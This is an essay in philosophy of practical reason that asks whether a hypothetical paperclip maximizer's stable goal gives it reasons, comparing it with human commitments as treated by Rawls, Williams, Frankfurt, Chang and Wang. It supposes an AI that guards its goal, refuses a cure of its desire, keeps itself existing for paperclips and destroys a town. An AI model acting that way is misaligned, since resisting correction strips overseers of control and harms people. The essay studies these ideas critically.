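Philosophers who think that coherence gives no reasons can also deny that stability does, since stability is a fit between what an agent wants and what it wants to want. If wanting paperclips doesn't create a reason to make them, it would be strange if wanting to keep wanting them did. In Raz's example, a tree that leans north gives him no reason to go north, and this would still be true if the tree were very hard to uproot.

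Subjectivists have more use for stability. A desire that someone would protect probably reflects what they care about, while one they would gladly be rid of may not. But Street's theory requires scrutinizing a judgment about reasons in light of one's other judgments about reasons, and the maximizer's calculation doesn't do that. And for subjectivists like Sobel, the agent's caring is what justifies the goal, and stability is at most a sign of that caring.

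An objectivist will think that stability makes the maximizer's situation worse, because if its goal is a mistake, the maximizer will use all its intelligence to protect that mistake. But the symmetry objection also applies to the objectivist's own values. If someone would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to other people's agony, their refusal is not evidence that this agony matters. For that, they have to rely on what agony is like, as Parfit did.

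Pluralists can accept the calculation, but as Copp pointed out, it is unimpressive for a standard to rank itself first. A pluralist would add that the vegetarian's careful review likewise can show only what she ought to do by the standards she brought to it, not what she ought to do full stop.

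## How human agents with deep commitments differ

A mother loves her daughter and has built much of her life around her. She wasn't argued into this love and couldn't be argued out of it. She would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to the girl, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. A sculptor who has spent forty years on figures that hardly anyone buys may be just as committed to his work. Most people think that both have good reason to do what they do. The paperclip maximizer also has a goal that it didn't reason its way into and wouldn't give up, so anyone who thinks that it lacks such reasons needs to explain how it differs from the mother and the sculptor.

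The mother's attachment to her daughter seems to affect what she has reason to do, and so does the sculptor's attachment to his work. An objectivist can say that the daughter matters and paperclips don't, because she can be happy or hurt, and that this gives everyone some reason to look after her. But the girl next door matters just as much, and the mother still has much more reason to spend her evenings with her own daughter. The sculptor's figures may not be very good, and he may have had no better reason to take up sculpture than the cello, yet his attachment still seems to give him reason to sculpt. A subjectivist can treat the maximizer in the same way as the mother. Anyone who wants to treat them differently has to explain how a human commitment differs from the maximizer's goal.

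### Counting blades of grass

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes a person who falls between the mother and the maximizer. This man's only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls would first look for a hidden explanation, such as an aversion to people, acquired early in life, that counting helps him indulge. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for him.

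This follows from Rawls's account of a person's good. A plan of life is rational for someone if, among the plans consistent with the principles of rational choice, it is the one they would choose after careful thought and with full awareness of the relevant facts. Their good is to carry out that plan successfully. Most people's plans would include friendship, knowledge and meaningful work. Rawls thinks this is partly because people enjoy using their abilities, especially in more complex activities, so that someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess. The grass-counter is an exception to this tendency, but the definition of a person's good still applies to him.

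The maximizer's plan seems to pass the same test, since it is consistent and the maximizer would choose it with full information. This doesn't yet show that the maximizer has most reason to carry out the plan, partly because the man enjoys counting. Rawls's definition mentions plans and not pleasure, but without the pleasure it is much harder to believe that an accurate count benefits the man, or that a heap of paperclips benefits a machine.

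Rawls's conclusion is also only about what is good for the grass-counter. Rawls points out that we can call someone a good assassin because he has the skills it is rational to want in an assassin, without thinking that anyone ought to want people killed. In his theory, the principles of justice have a separate basis and limit the plans that people may carry out, so the grass-counter may organise his days around lawns but may not knock down a family's house to plant one.

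### Projects that give a life its point

Bernard Williams, who argued that reasons must connect with an agent's motivations, also thought that some motivations matter far more than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, in much of his work he tried to keep moral theory from alienating people from what they care about most deeply. He called the most important of these concerns *ground projects*. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, explains that a ground project is something outside a person that she identifies with and that gives her life meaning. It may be altruistic, or it may be an involvement with one other person, such as a mother's with her daughter. It may also conflict radically with morality.

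A ground project gives someone a reason to go on living. Williams imagines an agent who weighs his grievances with life against his reasons for staying alive. *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living* notes that some of the agent's desires, such as the desire to drink coffee or light a cigarette, aren't among these reasons, because he wants those things only on the assumption that he will be alive to have them. But a mother who wants to see her daughter grow up, or a sculptor who wants to finish a figure, does have a reason to stay alive.

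By this test, the maximizer's goal looks like a perfect ground project. The maximizer's desire for paperclips doesn't depend on its own survival. Its goal also gives it a more reliable reason to go on existing than any human project could give a person. Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept alive for three hundred years. She has run out of things to want and finds her life empty, so she refuses to take the elixir again. The maximizer would always have something to want as long as there was metal left to make into paperclips.

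Unlike the maximizer, Elina can come to feel that her life is pointless, which gives her a need that a new project would meet. The maximizer keeps itself in existence only to make more paperclips. If it could make no more, it would have nothing to do, but it wouldn't find its existence empty, because it never considers whether its existence has a point. People may also have resources other than a new project. *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living* draws on the philosopher Morioka's account of joy to argue that people can find meaning even when their ground projects have collapsed.

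These differences help explain why it would be terrible to make the mother give up her daughter, and why nobody has to feel the same about making the maximizer give up paperclips. But they don't show that the maximizer has no reasons. Williams's argument that death is bad starts from the premise that anyone who desires something has, to that extent, a reason to resist whatever would prevent it, and this premise applies to the maximizer too. The depth of a person's commitment to a project doesn't justify it either. Piper observes that deeply embedded ends govern a person's whole existence whether or not they are rationally or morally justified.

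### Love and the unthinkable

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that love creates reasons. A father's children are valuable to him because he loves them. He doesn't love them because he has compared them with other children and found them more valuable. Since he loves them, the fact that something would help them is a reason for him to do it.

Frankfurt also tried to explain why people sometimes can't bring themselves to act against what they love. He called this inability *volitional necessity*. In one of his examples, a mother decides it would be best to give up her child for adoption, but when the moment comes, she can't. Nothing physically prevents her, and she still believes adoption would be best, but she finds handing over the child unthinkable. Unlike an addict who hates the craving he can't resist, she doesn't want to be someone who could give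 her child away.

The maximizer doesn't love paperclips in this sense. People who love someone won't accept a substitute, but the maximizer would melt down any paperclip to make two thinner ones. It also has no absolute boundaries, so hardly anything is unthinkable for it. It protects its goal only because losing the goal would mean fewer paperclips, whereas the mother would regard it as a loss to stop loving her daughter even if someone else would look after the girl perfectly.

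These differences are in how an agent cares, however, and an engineer might be able to remove them by building a machine that cherished one particular paperclip. It would keep the paperclip free of rust, refuse to exchange it for any other and be unable to bring itself to bend it. If love creates reasons regardless of its object, this machine has a reason to protect its paperclip. That seems only slightly easier to believe than the claim that the maximizer has reason to make a trillion paperclips.

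Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agreed that someone with this preference would have made no logical mistake, but he thought something would be badly wrong with that person's will and that we would rightly call them crazy. He could say the same about an agent that would trade a town for paperclips. But his standard seems to depend on what human beings can't help caring about, and it is unclear why a machine should be at fault for failing to meet it.

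### Committing oneself

Chang, in *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, also argues that people can create reasons, but by an act of will. Suppose someone is choosing between a career in philosophy and one in architecture, and neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary in architecture would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Chang calls such options *on a par*, meaning they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. The person can then commit herself, for example to the satisfactions of thinking about complex problems, by putting her "very self" behind them. This creates a reason, and she may now have most reason to become a philosopher.

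This sounds like bootstrapping, but Chang limits what a commitment can do. People already have what she calls *given* reasons, which come from their desires or from the value of the options. In her examples, people use a commitment to choose between options that their given reasons leave on a par. A man can't make drinking petrol a good idea by committing to it, because his given reasons don't leave drinking it and not drinking it on a par.

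Chang argues that a reason can bind someone who could cancel it at will, since given reasons can also disappear suddenly. A person who wakes up with long-term depression may lose both her passion for philosophy and her reason to pursue it overnight. And a pill that instantly removed a desire wouldn't show that reasons based on desires had never been binding.

The reply shows that a reason can bind even if it might not last, but it is less convincing about control. People make commitments largely so that they will keep going when they would prefer to stop. A commitment to exercise doesn't serve that purpose if the person can withdraw it whenever it rains. Chang could answer that putting one's very self behind something is not so easy to undo, but then people have less direct control over their created reasons than her theory implies.

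The theory does very little to support the maximizer's pursuit of paperclips, whatever its merits for people. If the maximizer's given reasons come from its desires, they already favour paperclips, so no commitment is needed to settle the choice. If they come from the value of the options, paperclips and the lives of a whole town are hardly on a par, so a commitment can't make paperclips the better choice. The theory does help with the hobbyist who makes paperclips in a shed. His given reasons may put that hobby on a par with building model railways, and committing to paperclips can then make them the better choice for him.

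### Several ends instead of one

None of these accounts identifies a single feature that gives people reasons and that no maximizer could have. But people also differ from the maximizer in having many ends, which check one another. If the sculptor is tempted to sell his sister's piano to pay for bronze, his affection for her counts against it. The maximizer has no second concern that could count against anything it does.

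For a subjectivist, an agent with more ends has more reasons. But having more ends doesn't explain why any of them gives reasons. Rawls's grass-counter has only one pleasure, and Rawls didn't conclude that nothing was good for him.

Artificial agents can have several objectives. A self-driving car, for example, typically scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress, lane-keeping and energy use. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that such systems don't experience conflicts between objectives as people do. Wang's main example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but they weren't equal either, since a slightly greater contribution to the war wouldn't have settled his choice. Wang calls such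 options *incommensurable*.

Wang describes two basic methods that engineers use to handle several objectives:

- *Scalarised optimisation* gives each objective a weight and adds up the results. One option then always comes out ahead unless there is an exact tie.
- *Pareto optimisation* lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. If the choice is between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, both options are on the list, because only one of them comes with cake.

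Neither method identifies which choices are hard. An agent that adds up weighted scores has in effect merged its ends into one, so it is more like the maximizer than the sculptor.

Wang suggests a possible remedy, in which an agent has several sets of weights and forms a preference only when they all agree. For example, the earlier agent that wants to make paperclips and count sand might accept two exchange rates, with a paperclip worth either four grains or six. It could build a factory on a beach, but this would leave 5,000 grains uncounted. The table gives the factory's net value in grains.

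| Extra paperclips from the factory | At four grains each | At six grains each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1,000 | +1,000 | No preference |
| 1,100 | −600 | +1,600 | No preference |
| 2,000 | +3,000 | +7,000 | Build |

A hundred extra paperclips don't settle the choice, just as a small improvement didn't settle the student's, but a thousand extra do.

Even an agent that could recognise a hard choice in this way would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. For Wang, an agent resolves a hard choice when it goes from having no preference to having one by deliberating and changing its own objectives. Unlike Chang's account of commitment, this doesn't assume that the agent creates a reason by willing it. If the student deliberates and decides to fight, he has remade himself to some extent, which he wouldn't have done by tossing a coin. Wang holds that no known technology lets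 AI agents revise their objectives in a similar way. Some systems do modify their own reward models, but under higher-level rules that people designed for their own purposes.

Chang thinks an AI system should stop whenever its options are on a par and let a person commit to one of them. Wang objects that this would often defeat the system's purpose, and that a self-driving car that kept handing decisions back to its driver would be dangerous. But Wang is also wary of letting AI agents resolve hard choices themselves, because an agent that can change its objectives may change them for the worse.

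Wang's argument is strong for systems explicitly built to optimise a score. It is less clear how much it shows about language models, the basis for many of today's agents. Wang sets these models aside because they predict text and, in Wang's view, only play the part of someone making a choice. Sekatskaya would dispute that view.

It is also doubtful that designers' rules affect an agent's reasons. Parents and schools, often for their own purposes, shape how children learn to question their values, yet those children can still resolve hard choices as adults. The maximizer doesn't face the Resolution Problem. Its preferences are complete, so it never encounters a hard choice or has occasion to remake itself.

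### What a commitment responds to

The mother's love also adapts to what her daughter is like. If the girl hates the piano, her mother lets her stop the lessons, and if she is afraid of the dark, her mother leaves a light on. Paperclips have no needs or wishes, so the maximizer examines an object only to find out whether it is a paperclip or how to turn it into one.

For an objectivist, this is the most important difference, and it is a difference in reasons. The girl's fear is a reason to leave a light on, and love makes her mother quick to notice it. Frankfurt would object that the mother doesn't love her daughter for her qualities, since she wouldn't exchange her for a child who had all the same qualities and a better temper. She wouldn't, but that shows only that the girl's qualities don't fully explain her mother's love. If the mother had devoted herself in the same way to a doorstop,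 most people would think she had made a mistake, even if they couldn't say which of her daughter's qualities made the difference.

An artificial agent could also respond to people's needs, at least in its behaviour. A robot nurse might turn down the lights when a patient wanted to sleep. Wang denies that any existing machine does this for a reason. Suppose a human driver and a self-driving car both refuse to take a 50% risk of killing a pedestrian to save a little time. Wang thinks only the human responds to a reason, because responding to reasons requires *intentionality* (mental states that are about something), and no known AI has it. If this is right, neither a robot nurse nor a paperclip-making robot built with known AI would respond to reasons. The argument doesn't apply to the imagined maximizer, which by stipulation has beliefs about the world and a goal.

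### Welfare and other people's claims

When a human project fails, the person usually suffers. The sculptor will be miserable if his studio burns down, and the grass-counter will be miserable if he has no grass to count. According to Rawls, people are happy, roughly, when a rational plan is going well and they feel confident that it will continue to. If the paperclip maximizer feels nothing, its failures are bad for nobody except perhaps people who wanted the paperclips.

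If an agent's own welfare gives it reasons, this is a real difference in reasons. But it can't fully explain why commitments matter, because the mother doesn't look after her daughter to make herself happy. If the girl were ill and the mother could either find a doctor or take a pill to stop worrying, she would have far more reason to find the doctor.

The pill also shows that the maximizer would gain little from having feelings. If it suffered whenever it missed a chance to make a paperclip, it would have a reason to end its suffering, and so might anyone who could help it. But curing it of its interest in paperclips would end the suffering just as well as building the factory, and would spare the town. It would refuse the cure because it wants paperclips, not out of concern for its welfare.

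People also answer to one another for how they live. The mother can explain to a friend why she turned down a job abroad, and her daughter can complain if her mother is never home. Rawls thinks this affects which plans are rational. Friendship, knowledge and meaningful work tend to help other people with their plans too, so people who want others' respect and goodwill have a further reason to pursue them. But that reason depends on wanting respect, which the maximizer would want only as a means.

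An objectivist may say instead that other people have claims on us whether or not we care about their opinion. If so, the townspeople have a claim against the maximizer too. The mother then differs from the maximizer in her psychology, because she listens when her daughter complains.

An artificial agent might be built to listen and to explain itself. Wang adds that how it made hard choices would also matter, because choosing at random weakens the connection between an agent's internal states and its actions, and so partly releases it from responsibility. If people ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, the agents will have to resolve them rather than choose at random.

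### Seeing a reason in hindsight

People are often unsure what they value, and they treat their commitments as open to correction. A loving father may wonder whether he pushes his son too hard. Rawls holds, as a principle of rational choice, that people who don't yet know which of several things they will want should try to keep all of them possible. An artificial agent can also be uncertain about its goal, as Petersen's and Armstrong's learners were. This openness seems valuable only if there is something to be right or wrong about, because otherwise changing a commitment would not correct a mistake.

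People talk as if they had corrected their values. For example, a man spends his thirties at the office and rarely sees his children. He knows that they wait up for him, and he doesn't mind. At sixty he minds very much, and he says, "I had every reason to go home, and I didn't see it." What he cares about has changed, but he hasn't learned any new facts about those evenings.

Jaeger argues that such remarks are a problem for theories like Street's. The father's values at thirty-five implied no reason to go home, so on Street's theory they can't have created the reason he now says he had. But if he had no such reason at the time, his remark seems to be false.

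Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, who are *quasi-realists*, can say more about the father's remark. They think that claims about reasons express attitudes but can still properly be called true. On this view, calling the father's remark true says little more than that he had reason to go home, which anyone who shares his present attitudes can say. Street has objected that quasi-realists leave open whether such reasons really existed, when their own naturalism should lead them to deny it. Jaeger replies that Street would face a sharper form of the same problem if she tried to make room for these reasons. If she doesn't, her theory leaves out something central to how people develop morally.

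Subjectivists can also deny that the father's values changed as much as he thinks. Shemmer argues that what people seem to care about is often not what they really care about. The father may have believed that he wanted to become a partner in the firm, when he really wanted his family to be secure and to admire him. If so, he already had a reason to go home, because his absence was depriving him of what he wanted. This is probably true of many people who regret their earlier lives, but the reply doesn't work for a man who really didn't care about his family.

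Shemmer gives the example of a young mountaineer who leaps from rock to rock without a rope and says he couldn't care less about spending his life in a wheelchair. Shemmer doesn't think that future suffering automatically gives everyone a reason to be careful now. But because people often misread their concerns, they can have reason to adopt stable policies towards the future rather than trust how they feel on the day. A policy of being home for dinner twice a week might have spared the father his regrets.

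Another reply uses Sobel's principle that future reasons transfer to the present. At sixty the father wants to be close to his children, so at thirty-five he had a reason to help his older self achieve this. But his reason would then depend on his later change of heart. If he had died at fifty-nine, still content with how he had lived, he would have had no such reason. And if he had come to resent every evening away from his desk, he would have had a reason to see even less of his children. When he says he should have gone home, he means that his children were waiting for him, not that he would later want to be close to them.

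An objectivist can accept the father's remark as true. The children's disappointment was always a reason to go home, and he now sees this. But not every change of values is a discovery. Someone who gave generously at twenty may say at sixty that he had every reason to keep the money and was too sentimental to see it. He may be as sure as the father is, so an objectivist needs a way to tell which of them has learned something.

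The same difficulty arises for a machine. Suppose programmers rewrite the maximizer to care about people's welfare, and it looks back at the town it destroyed and concludes that it had reason to stop. An objectivist can agree. A subjectivist who used Shemmer's reply to defend the father can't use that reply here, because the old maximizer had no deeper concern that it had misread. But if programmers had instead rewritten a machine that cared about welfare to want only paperclips, it might look back on the hospitals it had built and conclude just as confidently that it had reason to make paperclips with the steel instead.
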